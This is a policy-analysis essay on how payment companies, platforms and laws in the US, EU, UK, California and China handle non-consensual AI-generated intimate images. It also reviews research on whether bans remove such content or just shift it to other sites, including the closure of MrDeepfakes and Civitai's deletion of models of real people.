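On 22 August 2025, American attorneys general asked the payment companies to do more of this. They sent one letter to search engine companies and another to the legal heads of Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple, the last two because of their phone payment services. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2025) lists signatories from 44 states and three territories, which explains why some news reports counted 44 attorneys general and others 47.

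In the letter, the attorneys general asked each company how it identified and cut off payments for tools and sites that make or spread non-consensual deepfakes. They urged the companies to be "more aggressive" and pointed out that some of these sites display card and wallet logos, according to Payment Expert (2025). They also cited earlier cases in which payment companies had withdrawn their services, as evidence that this was possible. Payments Dive reports that they also wanted the companies to commit to further action, but none of the six appears to have published such a commitment.

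The letter was a request without legal force, but the attorneys general who sent it enforce consumer protection law, and one of them made the threat explicit. The South Carolina Attorney General's press release *Attorney General Alan Wilson demands payment platforms stop enabling predators* (2025) warned the companies of "potential legal consequences". It also told them to stop helping people profit from "AI-generated pornography", which covers far more than the non-consensual images in the letter. A cautious compliance officer who read both might decide it was safest to drop every site with sexual AI content.

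American courts have limited this kind of pressure before. In 2015 the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop serving Backpage, a classified-advertising site with adult listings, and both did. A federal appeals court ruled for Backpage, reasoning that a public official may not use threats to make card companies cut off a publisher. The attorneys general have a stronger legal position as long as they target only NCII, which most states now prohibit. That position would be much weaker if they used the same letter to discourage lawful pornography.

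### Is this a good way to make rules?

Pressure from payment companies works quickly and across borders. Civitai implemented the content categories that processors wanted within hours, using software that could first test a rule on hundreds of images. A site that takes Visa or Mastercard depends on them wherever its servers are.

Payment pressure also reached models that the law had not clearly covered. Ding and colleagues point out that several state laws criminalise creating intimate deepfakes without making clear who in the supply chain counts as the creator. Payment processors don't have to answer that question. Civitai's earlier limits on suggestive pictures and paid requests had left tens of thousands of models of real people available. Its payment problems led to their removal within a week, although users copied many of them to Hugging Face.

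But Civitai's account suggests that payment processors mainly wanted it to remove all mature content, as they had asked. Civitai still hosts that content and removed its models of real people because it was willing to give those up. This was good for the women those models depicted, but it came out of a negotiation about pornography in general, and a different site might have offered a different concession.

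In April, people who made lawful fictional images on the banned themes lost their place on the site because a payment company was uncomfortable, and nobody had to show that the images harmed anyone. Sex workers have had this problem for longer. Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, an adult-industry trade association, told 404 Media that Stripe had banned nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses in the association's 2023 report. That figure may be too high, because the association has an interest in the issue and people who had been banned may have been keener to respond. Stabile also argued that performers who can't use ordinary processors have to sell through platforms that take a much larger share of their income.

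Stripe's broad rule against pornography also worked unevenly in 2023. While it refused adult performers, Stripe processed payments for Civitai and for another site that reserved sexual image generation for paying subscribers. That site's terms banned non-consensual deepfakes, but 404 Media easily found them there. Stripe did not answer 404 Media's questions, and it may not have known what the site was selling. Payment companies see a merchant's description of itself, and "AI image generator" is easier to approve than "adult performer", so a rule against pornography falls hardest on people who are open about their work.

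Hany Farid, an image forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in the same article that people should ask why Visa, Mastercard and PayPal support and profit from such services. His argument is compatible with the complaint about censorship. A processor that cuts off a site that digitally undresses strangers is refusing to fund abuse, and few people would want it to wait for a conviction. The censorship complaint is much stronger when processors use the same discretion against hypnosis scenes between fictional adults. A payment company could address most of that complaint by limiting its rules to unlawful content and images made without consent, but it would then have to learn more about its merchants than it does now.

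Appeals are the other weak point. The processor's contract is with the site, so an uploader whose model is removed has no standing to complain to the processor and may never learn which processor it was. Even the site may get little explanation, as Civitai found when its processor left early. Appeals about money are rare elsewhere too. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found no social platform that let users appeal penalties for breaking its rules on earning from AI content, and Medium, a publishing site, explicitly rules out such appeals.

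In October 2026, Civitai replaced its appeal form with one that owners of removed models can reach directly, according to Releasebot. Moderators can use it to restore a model that someone wrongly identified as depicting a real person. The form is of little use to uploaders who disagree with the ban on models of real people, because Civitai adopted the ban to satisfy payment companies, which have no appeal form for Civitai's users.

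## What does the law require of intermediaries?

The law usually requires less of intermediaries than payment companies do; payment companies pushed Civitai into deleting pictures that no law prohibited. Legal duties depend on whether a company stores content, offers tools or runs a model. A law may require an intermediary to remove an item after a complaint, keep certain tools off the market or mark AI-made content, or it may make the intermediary pay when it helps someone else break the law.

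### Removal after a complaint

In the United States, the removal duty comes from the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (US Congress, 2025). The Act also makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years, or three if the person depicted is under 18. Cole (2026), in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that the first person sentenced under the Act received 15 years for crimes that included threats of violence to numerous victims. Most of that sentence must come from other charges or multiple counts.

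The other part of the Act applies to platforms. If a woman finds a fake nude of herself on a picture-sharing site, she or someone she authorises can send the site a signed request with enough information to find the image, a brief statement that she believes in good faith it is not consensual, and contact details. The site then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. A cropped repost is not identical, so she may have to report it separately.

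The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this part. In its guidance, the FTC tells platforms to accept removal requests from people without accounts. It also recommends giving each request a tracking number and using hashes to help prevent removed images from being reposted.

According to an FTC (2026) warning letter, the Act covers services that are open to the public and either mainly provide a forum for user-generated content or regularly make NCII available. Congress excluded email and internet access providers and, according to the law blog Inside Privacy, services made up mainly of content that the provider has preselected. A stock library that reviews every file could rely on that last exclusion, although its contributors are in a sense users.

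Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, writing for a privacy professionals' association, think the Act's coverage test applies to each service, not to the whole company. The FTC sent reminders to Apple, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft in May 2026, but all four run services where people share pictures or messages, so the reminders don't settle whether an app store is covered. An API reseller returns a result to one customer and probably isn't a forum. A model host is covered for the pictures its users post, but the Act requires it to remove intimate images, not LoRAs.

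The platform duties began on 19 May 2026. A day later the FTC sent warnings to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, because they appeared to have no process for removal requests. This was an odd use of the law, because a nudify site that adds a complaint form still makes the images, and it may send each one privately to the user who asked for it. The person pictured would then find the image elsewhere, if at all. In September the FTC was still collecting complaints through a dedicated website, according to its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

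The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers every kind of illegal content. Under Article 16, any person or organisation can notify a hosting service of content they consider illegal, and the service must handle the notice in a timely, diligent and objective way. The DSA sets no deadline in hours, but under Article 6 a host that knows about illegal content and doesn't remove it expeditiously loses its protection from liability.

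"Illegal content" in the DSA includes unlawful products and services, so someone can report an app or a LoRA as well as a picture. The European Commission lists Apple's App Store and Google Play as very large platforms, which have extra duties to assess and reduce risks. Model hosts clearly fit the definition of a hosting service because they store files that users provide. Stock libraries do too, though one that selects and sells contributors' files may play too active a part to keep the Article 6 liability protection. An API reseller creates new material on request, and is as hard to classify as ChatGPT.

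Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 applies to search engines and to services where users can encounter one another's content. Since March 2025, the latter have had to take down illegal content swiftly once they know about it. In February 2026, ministers proposed a 48-hour limit for taking down non-consensual intimate images.

Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* reports that Ofcom, the British regulator, treated its investigation of X over the Grok images as urgent. But Ofcom said it could not investigate how the standalone Grok service created such images, because the Online Safety Act did not cover chatbots of that kind. A reseller that returns an image only to the customer who requested it seems to fall into the same gap, which ministers have promised to close.

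| | US Take It Down Act | EU Digital Services Act | UK Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | The person shown, or someone they authorise | Anyone | Users and people affected by the content |
| Deadline | 48 hours | No fixed number of hours | "Swiftly"; 48 hours proposed for NCII |
| Maximum penalty | $53,088 per violation | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
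| First enforcement | Warnings to 12 nudify companies, May 2026 | €120 million fine on X, December 2025 | £20,000 fine on the message board 4chan, October 2025 |
| Stock library | Probably not | Probably | Possibly |
| App store | Unclear | Yes | Generally not for the apps it lists |
| API reseller | Probably not | Unclear | Not if each result goes to one customer |
| Model host | For pictures, not model files | Yes, including model files | Yes, for what users share |

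None of these first cases punished a platform for removing content too slowly. The Commission fined X over its verification badges, its advertising records and researchers' access to data, and Ofcom fined 4chan for ignoring requests for information. Ofcom also fined the operator of a nudify site £50,000 in November 2025 for failing to check visitors' ages.

### Do short deadlines remove the wrong things?

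A platform that receives a complaint under the Take It Down Act may be unable to verify it. The image could be a fake of the complainant, a consensual picture of an adult performer whom somebody wants to harass, or an AI-generated face that its maker thought was fictional but that resembles a real person.

The penalties all favour removal. If a moderator thinks there is one chance in ten that a complaint is valid, leaving the picture up carries an expected penalty of up to about $5,300 (a tenth of $53,088), and few pictures earn a platform anything like that. The actual risk is lower, because the FTC would have to notice and bring a case, and the Act penalises only a failure to "reasonably comply". It is still higher than the risk of taking the picture down, because Congress has protected platforms from liability for mistaken removals made in good faith on facts that made unlawful publication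 apparent.

The removal provisions of the Take It Down Act also lack three safeguards that Congress put into American copyright law. Under copyright law, someone who files a complaint must declare under penalty of perjury that they are authorized to act for the owner, and can be liable for knowingly misrepresenting the facts. The uploader can send a counter-notice to have the material restored. In its guidance on the Take It Down Act, the FTC tells platforms to inform complainants of the outcome but does not mention informing the uploader.

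Even with those safeguards, many copyright complaints are faulty. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample of mostly automated complaints sent to Google's search engine. About 4% concerned material that clearly did not match the copyrighted work, and there was some doubt about the validity of nearly a third. A woman who reports a picture of herself is much less likely to be mistaken than a program scanning for song titles, so the figures are more useful as a warning about what happens when companies automate both the filing and the handling of complaints.

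The criminal offence of publishing intimate images of adults does not apply to matters of public concern, which generally receive greater constitutional protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*. The removal duty has no such exception, so a politician could demand the removal of an intimate picture that is evidence of misconduct, and the platform would have two days to decide whether to risk refusing.

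The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) protects uploaders better than the US Take It Down Act does. A host that removes something must give the uploader its reasons, and all but the smallest online platforms must also let the uploader appeal. Platforms can suspend the processing of notices from people who frequently send clearly unfounded ones. These protections cost platforms money and do nothing for a victim whose image is spreading. Quick removal matters because nobody can recall an intimate image once thousands of people have copied it. But the DSA's protections mostly apply after removal, so Congress could have kept the 48-hour deadline and still given uploaders a way to get lawful pictures restored.

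### Banned tools

Removing an image leaves the tool that made it in place. The EU has now banned some of the tools by amending its AI Act, and the European Commission (December 2026) announced the start in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. Since 2 December, the ban has covered AI systems that make sexual or intimate depictions of an identifiable person without consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company can breach it in any of three ways:

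- placing a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such content
- placing a system on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it
- using a system to make it

Fines under the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, with a lower ceiling for small companies. The Act does not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so criminal law applies instead to a teenager who uses AI to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph.

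The safeguards test matters most for general-purpose image tools. A nudify app fails the purpose test, but the maker of an ordinary photo editor can truthfully say it built the editor for something else, and then has to show that it took reasonable steps. Legislators did not set a maximum failure rate, so regulators and courts will have to decide how good a filter must be. An editor that undresses people on a plain request, as most of the models in AI Forensics' test did, would be hard to defend, but a filter that a determined user beats once in a thousand attempts might well be reasonable.

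Whether a store or host can breach the ban depends on the AI Act's definitions. "Placing on the market" means supplying a system in the EU for the first time. The app maker usually does that, and a store that carries the app is at most a distributor, which the ban doesn't mention. However, the Act defines an importer as a company in the EU that places on the market a system bearing the name of a company from outside the EU. A regulator could argue that a store's European subsidiary is an importer when it offers an American developer's app, though the definition fits shipped goods better than apps in a catalogue.

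Under the DSA, a banned app is illegal content, so anyone can report it, and a store that knows about it and does nothing risks losing its protection from liability. The AI Act leaves those liability rules unchanged. Stores and hosts therefore have no clear duty to search for banned tools but a strong reason to remove the ones that people report.

The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover banned practices. Model hosts have better grounds for arguing that a model file isn't a system at all. The Act's introductory text treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. On that reading, the ban covers a Space that undresses an uploaded photograph but not a LoRA of an actress offered for download. The Space's author would be the first to be held responsible, but Hugging Face runs the Space, so the company's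 position is less certain than that of a host that only stores files.

A reseller that offers an image system under its own name can count as the system's provider, and would then need its own reasonable safeguards. The law affects a stock library only through the generator it offers to customers.

Britain has used criminal law instead. Ministers announced in January 2026 that they would use the Crime and Policing Bill to make it an offence to supply tools designed to create non-consensual intimate images. This test is narrower than the EU's because it depends on what a tool was designed to do, so it doesn't cover a general-purpose editor with poor filters. The same bill created an offence for tools made to produce child sexual abuse images.

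xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on nudification technology three days before it was due to take effect on 1 August 2026. Masnick (2026), who writes about technology law and has no sympathy for the apps, thinks xAI is right that the law is unconstitutionally broad. Minnesota did not limit the ban to non-consensual uses, although the state's Supreme Court had already shown legislators how to write a law on intimate images that would survive a constitutional challenge. The ban seemingly applies even to adults who want edited nudes of themselves, which the EU's ban allows. The judge refused xAI's request for an emergency order, mainly because the company had waited almost three months to sue, according to Masnick and Gellis (2026), so the refusal is little indication of whether the law is constitutional.

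### Marking

Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative systems must add machine-readable marks to their output so that it can be detected as AI-made. They had until 2 December to do this for systems already on the market. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

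These duties apply at the start of the chain. In the case of the mayor and the envelope of cash, the image model's provider should have arranged for a machine-readable mark, and the photo app may have had to do the same. A person who made the picture for fun had no duty to disclose anything. Neither the stock library that sold the picture nor the news site that published it used an AI system to make it, so Article 50 does not clearly bind either of them. Adobe's labels disappeared at this same point in the chain in 2023. The DSA lists the labelling of deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms can take to reduce risks, but stock libraries are not on the Commission's list of those platforms.

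California's rules reach further down the supply chain. The state's AI Transparency Act originally covered only companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. These companies must embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. When they license their systems to others, the contract must require licensees to keep the disclosure function, which makes one kind of pass-through term a legal requirement. A company that learns a licensee has disabled the function must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Violations of the Act carry penalties of $5,000 each per day.

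A 2025 amendment postponed these duties until 2 August 2026 and added others for companies that only distribute content or generative systems. From 1 January 2027, large social networks, file-sharing sites and search engines must check files for provenance data, show users what they find and not knowingly remove it. Sites that offer generative systems for download must not knowingly provide one that leaves out the required disclosures. This last rule applies directly to model hosts and could be hard to follow for open-weight models, whose marking step is easy to skip. A host that has never checked its models would probably not be in breach, because the rule covers only knowing violations.

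China's rules came earliest and go furthest. Since 1 September 2025, its labelling measures have required services that generate AI content to add hidden labels in the file's metadata, and visible labels where viewers might otherwise be misled. Platforms that distribute content must check for the hidden label. If the metadata identifies a file as AI-made, the platform labels it as such. If only the uploader has declared it, the platform labels it as possibly AI-made. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of generation, it labels the file as suspected AI-made. These categories sensibly reflect the strength of the evidence, although the third depends on the accuracy of the platform's detector.

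The Chinese measures also cover app stores, which must ask each app maker whether the app generates AI content and check its labelling. The measures forbid removing or forging labels, or supplying tools for doing so.

| | EU, Article 50 | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marks from older systems | 2 August 2026 for generators; 1 January 2027 for platforms and model hosts | 1 September 2025 |
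| Stock library | Only for its own generator | Only for its own generator, if large enough, unless it counts as a file-sharing site | As a distributor, if it publishes users' files in China |
| App store | No | No | Must check apps' labelling |
| API reseller | If it provides the system under its own name | Must keep the disclosure function if its supplier is covered | If it offers generation to the public in China |
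| Model host | Only for systems it provides itself | Must not knowingly offer systems without the disclosures | As a distributor, for content that users publish |

### Does Section 230 protect a company that runs a model?

If the woman in the fake nude wanted compensation from a company as well as removal, the first obstacle in the United States would be Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1996 to override the Prodigy ruling. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The protection does not extend to federal criminal law or intellectual property, so it does not shield a stock library from a copyright claim, which is probably the claim that libraries fear most.

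Section 230 clearly protects a site when a user uploads a finished picture, but its protection is disputed when the company's own model makes the picture. Congress defined the provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it, so a picture can have more than one provider. Companies can argue that the user supplies the idea, the photograph and the instruction, and that the model is a neutral tool, like a word processor. Courts have protected services whose tools people used unlawfully, as long as the services did not contribute materially to what made the content unlawful.

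The argument against Section 230 protection seems stronger for nudified images, because the user supplies an ordinary photograph and the unlawful part, the fake body, comes entirely from the model. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI output goes beyond selecting other people's content and so would not be protected. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, have also said that it was not meant to cover generative AI. Remarks at a hearing and legislators' later opinions do not bind courts, though, and the question still appears to be open in the appeals courts.

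The Grok cases may help settle whether the AI company or the user is liable for generated images. Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn (2026) describe how xAI, while defending itself against claims that it is liable for Grok's images, sued one of its own users over the same problem. Suing the user fits the argument that the person who typed the prompt made the picture. Sherman reports that in November attorneys general in Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

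If courts decide that running a model counts as creating its output, resellers will be much more exposed to liability than companies that only store files. Civitai would keep its protection for pictures that users upload but lose it for pictures made with its own generator. A Hugging Face Space would be harder to judge, because its author chose the code and the model.

App stores process payments, though they don't store the images or run the models. In a suit over casino-style games, a federal judge in California ruled that Section 230 protects Apple and Google when they publish apps but not when they process in-app purchases. That distinction matters for San Francisco's attempt to hold both companies responsible for nudify apps.

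### San Francisco and the thirteen apps

San Francisco sued the operators of 16 undressing websites in 2024. One of them, Briver LLC, agreed to a permanent ban on running such sites and a $100,000 penalty, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Operators are often anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, which meets the first of Kraakman's conditions for bringing in a gatekeeper. A California Legislature analysis gives the same reason for a 2025 law aimed at companies that support these operators, and lists hosting providers, payment processors and promoters as examples.

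That law is the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), or AB 621. It allows claims against anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" the making and disclosure of sexual deepfakes without consent. Proving what a large company knew is difficult, so legislators added a procedure that establishes knowledge:

1. A person shown in a deepfake, or a public prosecutor, sends the company evidence that its services keep a "deepfake pornography service" running.
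2. The company has 30 days to take all necessary steps to stop providing those services.
3. If it does not, a court will presume that the company broke the law, and the company has to prove otherwise.

A prosecutor can seek $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the company acted with malice, without proving that anyone was harmed. Someone shown in the images can instead claim up to $50,000 per work, or $250,000 if there was malice. A nudify service cannot use terms that forbid non-consensual use as a defense.

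On 16 July 2026, City Attorney David Chiu sent letters to Apple and Google about 13 apps, eight on Apple's store and five on Google's. The apps were presented as face-swapping tools, but investigators found that they could put a person's face on an explicit image or generate a fake nude. Chiu accused the stores of aiding and abetting by carrying the apps, processing their payments and taking a share. TechSpot reports that he gave the companies 28 days to explain how they would comply, and wanted them to stop processing the developers' payments and run recurring reviews to catch replacement apps.

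The letters emphasize the companies' role in processing payments. InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026) ("Apple and Google must remove apps that undress people in pictures") reports that, according to the letters, the companies had been on notice for almost a year about processing payments for illegal purchases. That timing fits the letter that attorneys general sent to Apple and Google, as payment companies, in August 2025. AB 621 does not apply to conduct that Section 230 protects, so the city would have a stronger case against the stores' payment business than against their decision to list an app.

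The city's harder problem is showing that an app is a deepfake pornography service, whose "primary purpose" must be to make sexual deepfakes. Apple could reply that people use a face-swap app mainly to put their friends into film scenes. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps and found that 70% would put a face on a nude image, although none was advertised as a nudify app, according to TechSpot. If most face-swap apps can do this, the ability alone can't show what an app is mainly for. The city would need evidence of how people use the app or how its maker promotes it. If the app doesn't meet the definition, the city loses the presumption and has to prove that the store knowingly or recklessly helped someone make and disclose the images.

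The size of the possible penalties is also unclear, because AB 621 doesn't define a violation. If each app counted as one violation, 13 apps would cost the two companies a combined $325,000, a trivial sum for either, but if each sale counted, a thousand sales would cost $25 million.

Google removed all five of its apps. According to MacRumors, Apple removed three of its eight and began terminating their developers' accounts, and it told the developers of four others to fix violations or face removal. That leaves one app unaccounted for. Apple could justify its removals under its own rules, so neither company had to accept that AB 621 applied to it.

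In *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Chiu (2026) next wrote to Meta on 9 September about 332 Facebook and Instagram advertisements that the Tech Transparency Project had identified. Of these, 182 led to apps that the group had confirmed could undress people or put them into sexual videos. He relied on the federal duty to report apparent child sexual abuse material and on California's unfair competition law, not on AB 621. This avoids the question of the apps' main purpose, because the advertisements themselves were the apparent offence.

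In May, a coalition of 55 civil society groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against the app store operators Apple and Google, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation in the coalition.

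## Does removal reduce harmful content or move it?

Takedown notices, tool bans, payment conditions and lawsuits remove something from one place. The people who wanted it may give up, or they may find it on another service, which is called displacement.

If a ban removes *R* items and leads users to post *dR* items elsewhere, the net reduction is *R*(1 − *d*). Suppose a model host deletes 1,000 LoRAs of real people and users re-upload 60% of them to other sites. The supply falls by 1,000 × (1 − 0.6) = 400, although the host can truthfully report 1,000 removals. In principle *d* can exceed 1, for example if news of the ban attracts new uploaders, and the ban then increases the supply.

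The formula counts every item equally, so it can understate a ban's effect. If the 600 remaining LoRAs are harder to find and each gets a quarter of its former downloads, total downloads fall by 85%.

### Three forums after MrDeepfakes closed

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, making it almost certain to become law. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed because a critical supplier had stopped serving it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) treated the two events as a single shock and looked for its effects on three other sites.

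One of the three sites was 4chan, an anonymous message board with a section where people ask others to find or make sexual images. The researchers called the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the House vote.

A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because a forum can grow for reasons unrelated to either event. The researchers instead used a synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without the events:

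1. They took the section devoted to deepfakes and, from the same site, the sections for other kinds of pornography.
2. Software gave each of the other sections a weight of zero or more, with all the weights adding up to one. It chose the weights so that the weighted average followed the deepfake section as closely as possible before the events.
3. They kept the weights fixed and calculated the same average for the weeks afterwards.
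4. The gap between the real count and this average is the estimated effect.

For example, the average of two ordinary sections might match a deepfake section that receives 1,500 posts a week. If those two sections later receive 1,200 and 2,200 posts a week, the predicted count for the deepfake section is 1,700. If it actually receives 2,400, the estimated effect is 700 posts a week.

To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the procedure for each ordinary section, as if the events had targeted it. They then ranked the sections by how large the prediction error was after the events relative to before. If the effect is real, the deepfake section should rank at or near the top.

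| Section | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes: posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes: newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated: posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, fakes: posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities: posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, requests: posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

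Because the test ranked only ten sections of 4chan, the lowest p-value it could produce was 0.100. The request board's result had that p-value, but this is weaker evidence than the usual threshold of 0.05 requires.

The 4chan figure is the largest in the table, but it counts all posts, including requests that nobody answered. Cui, Wu and Zhang (*From Celebrities to Anyone*, 2026) later collected 80,366 posts from the same board over 41 days and identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos among them, about three for every ten posts. If that ratio also held in 2025, the 3,294 extra posts would have included about 1,000 extra images and videos a week. More than half of the images and videos in the 2026 study depicted people who weren't celebrities.

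### Did the two events cause the increase?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro concluded that the events mainly moved activity between sites, and in places they wrote that the Act's passage caused the increases. Their data don't support a claim that strong.

The increase on Website A began before either event. Posts in its deepfake section started to rise relative to the comparison in mid-March, and the gap was clear by mid-April. The researchers suggested that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required platforms to assess their risks by 16 March. They repeated the analysis with that date and got a similar gap of 763 posts a week, but that result can't show which law mattered, if either did. Users could hardly have anticipated the other event, a supplier dropping MrDeepfakes.

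On Website B, only the AI-generated category grew significantly, and it presumably includes pictures of people who don't exist. The categories for fakes and celebrities did not change significantly. Users choose their own tags, so some may have stopped using tags that could attract complaints.

All of 4chan was down from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the House vote. The request board and the sections it was compared with were all still recovering when the study's "after" period began. They may have recovered at different speeds, which could skew the comparison.

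A broader problem is that the comparison sections contain ordinary pornography, which better AI tools would affect much less. A new image or video generator released that spring could have made the deepfake sections grow faster than the others, regardless of what happened in Congress or at MrDeepfakes. Cui and colleagues found that people could by then make a sexual video from a single photograph, while older face-swapping software had required considerable skill.

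MrDeepfakes also seems to have had too few posts to explain the increase. It had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or about 134 a week. If all of that posting had moved to Website A, it would account for less than a fifth of the 737 extra weekly posts there. Website A's deepfake section was already much busier, with roughly 1,500 posts a week over the study period.

The contributor figures support the same conclusion. An extra 111 newly active contributors a week for 23 weeks comes to about 2,550, while MrDeepfakes had 1,880 contributors in its lifetime. The researchers counted anyone who posted after a two-month gap as newly active, so the total may include some people more than once.

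These comparisons are imperfect because MrDeepfakes may have been busier than average in its last months. Many of its users also only watched, and some of them may have started asking for images elsewhere once the site was gone. Still, most of the growth probably came from people other than MrDeepfakes' regular posters.

The study therefore doesn't measure *d*. That would have required tracking how many of MrDeepfakes' contributors or files turned up on other sites. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) examined discussion on a rival site after Reddit acted against some of Reddit's communities. It found that activity on the rival site and talk of migration can diverge, and it could not establish from either that particular people had moved.

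The study is better evidence on deterrence. If the vote and the closure had frightened people into stopping, activity on these three sites should have fallen, but overall it did not. However, the study tested the effect of announcing the law, not of removing images. The Act's duty to remove reported images began only in May 2026, after the data end, and the researchers saw no evidence that the three sites were taking deepfakes down during the study. Removal could have a quite different effect.

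### The models that Civitai deleted

Files are easier to follow than people because a copied file is identical to the original. When Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies, its users copied the models to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them that July.

Users began coordinating the copying on the chat service Discord in early May, when Civitai first signalled that its rules would change, and stepped it up when Civitai announced the ban. Civitai's notice period was fair to people who wanted to keep their own work, but it also gave the archivists time to finish.

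If Civitai still had about the 34,439 models of well-known people that Hawkins and colleagues counted in late 2024, the copies on Hugging Face amounted to about 15% of the collection, which gives a rough estimate of *d*. The collection had probably grown since then, which would lower the estimate, but including copies on other sites would raise it.

Cui and colleagues found a much higher figure, but it doesn't measure *d*. They studied sexual models shared on 4chan, nearly all of them through a single archive. Of the models on that archive, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded. This is the share of surviving models that a host had deleted, whereas *d* is the share of deleted models that survive, which this sample can't show because it excludes models that vanished completely. The finding still shows that deletion often fails for the models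 people want most, and Cui and colleagues reasonably conclude that hosts should focus on stopping harmful models before publication.

Hugging Face removed only some of the models that Transformer reported, and by 24 July 2025 a brief further search had found many more from the same uploaders. In a 2026 follow-up, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, Transformer reported that the site still hosted many such tools and that most of the uploaders it had identified appeared to have kept their accounts.

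A public search tool matched Civitai's deleted models to their new locations, so anyone could find the copies. This made the displacement worse, because a model that is easy to find loses few of its users. But Hugging Face's moderators could have used the same tool to review the copies without waiting for journalists to send links.

Other users moved to Tensor.Art, until it adopted similar restrictions in July 2025. Maiberg described creators as running out of easy hosting options. If 60% of models survived each ban, 1,000 models would fall to 600 after the first and 360 after the second. The real decline is probably slower, because the uploaders who remain after one ban are the most determined and so are more likely to remain after the next.

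Some activity may also have moved to 4chan. *It Takes a Forum* recorded a brief rise there in mentions of models, LoRAs and other resources in July and August 2025, and described it as possible displacement from Civitai. The data start on 9 June, after the ban, so the rise can't be compared with the level before it. The rise coincided with Tensor.Art's restrictions, which might explain it at least as well.

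The same study contains a small piece of evidence that the ban worked. In July, a 4chan user complained that people now had to make private replacements for Civitai's celebrity LoRAs, and that LoRAs of two particular women could not be found. Making a LoRA takes some skill and time, so each missing file probably stops a few people who would have downloaded it.

### What bans can achieve

Research on other kinds of banned communities is more encouraging, especially about less committed members. The closest parallel to the closure of MrDeepfakes is Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum that technology companies tried to shut down in late 2022. Cloudflare stopped protecting it from cyberattacks that September, and other suppliers and several of the largest network operators followed. The forum went completely offline twice, for about a week each time, but its owner found other suppliers both times.

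In *No Easy Way Out*, Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) compared the forum's activity before and after the disruption. Posts, active users and traffic fell by about half. Roughly 87% of casual users left, but half of the core members stayed. Some activity moved to the messaging app Telegram, and newcomers to the forum became more toxic during their first few weeks.

The harassment forum shrank to half its former size, which is a real gain for the people it targets, even after allowing for what moved to Telegram. Vu and colleagues therefore seem too harsh in regarding the campaign as a failure because the forum survived. But the remaining users were disproportionately the committed ones, who probably did most of the harm.

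*Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring the net effect across the whole web. It examined 165 bans of 101 influencers, comparing those already banned with others banned later, and used Google searches and Wikipedia page views to measure public interest. Twelve months after a ban, interest had fallen by an estimated 63% on Google and 43% on Wikipedia.

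These measures don't depend on any one social network, so they can detect interest in an influencer who has moved to another. They would miss loyal followers who go straight to the new site without searching. Displacement is probably a bigger problem for nudify apps than for influencers, because a ban makes it harder for an influencer to reach the large audience they need, while someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate needs only one working tool.

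Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also review earlier studies, which disagree. After Reddit banned two hateful communities in 2015, their former members posted less on Reddit and used less hateful language there. Those who moved to Voat, a rival site, became more toxic. When Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American right, Parler's users did not use fringe platforms less overall.

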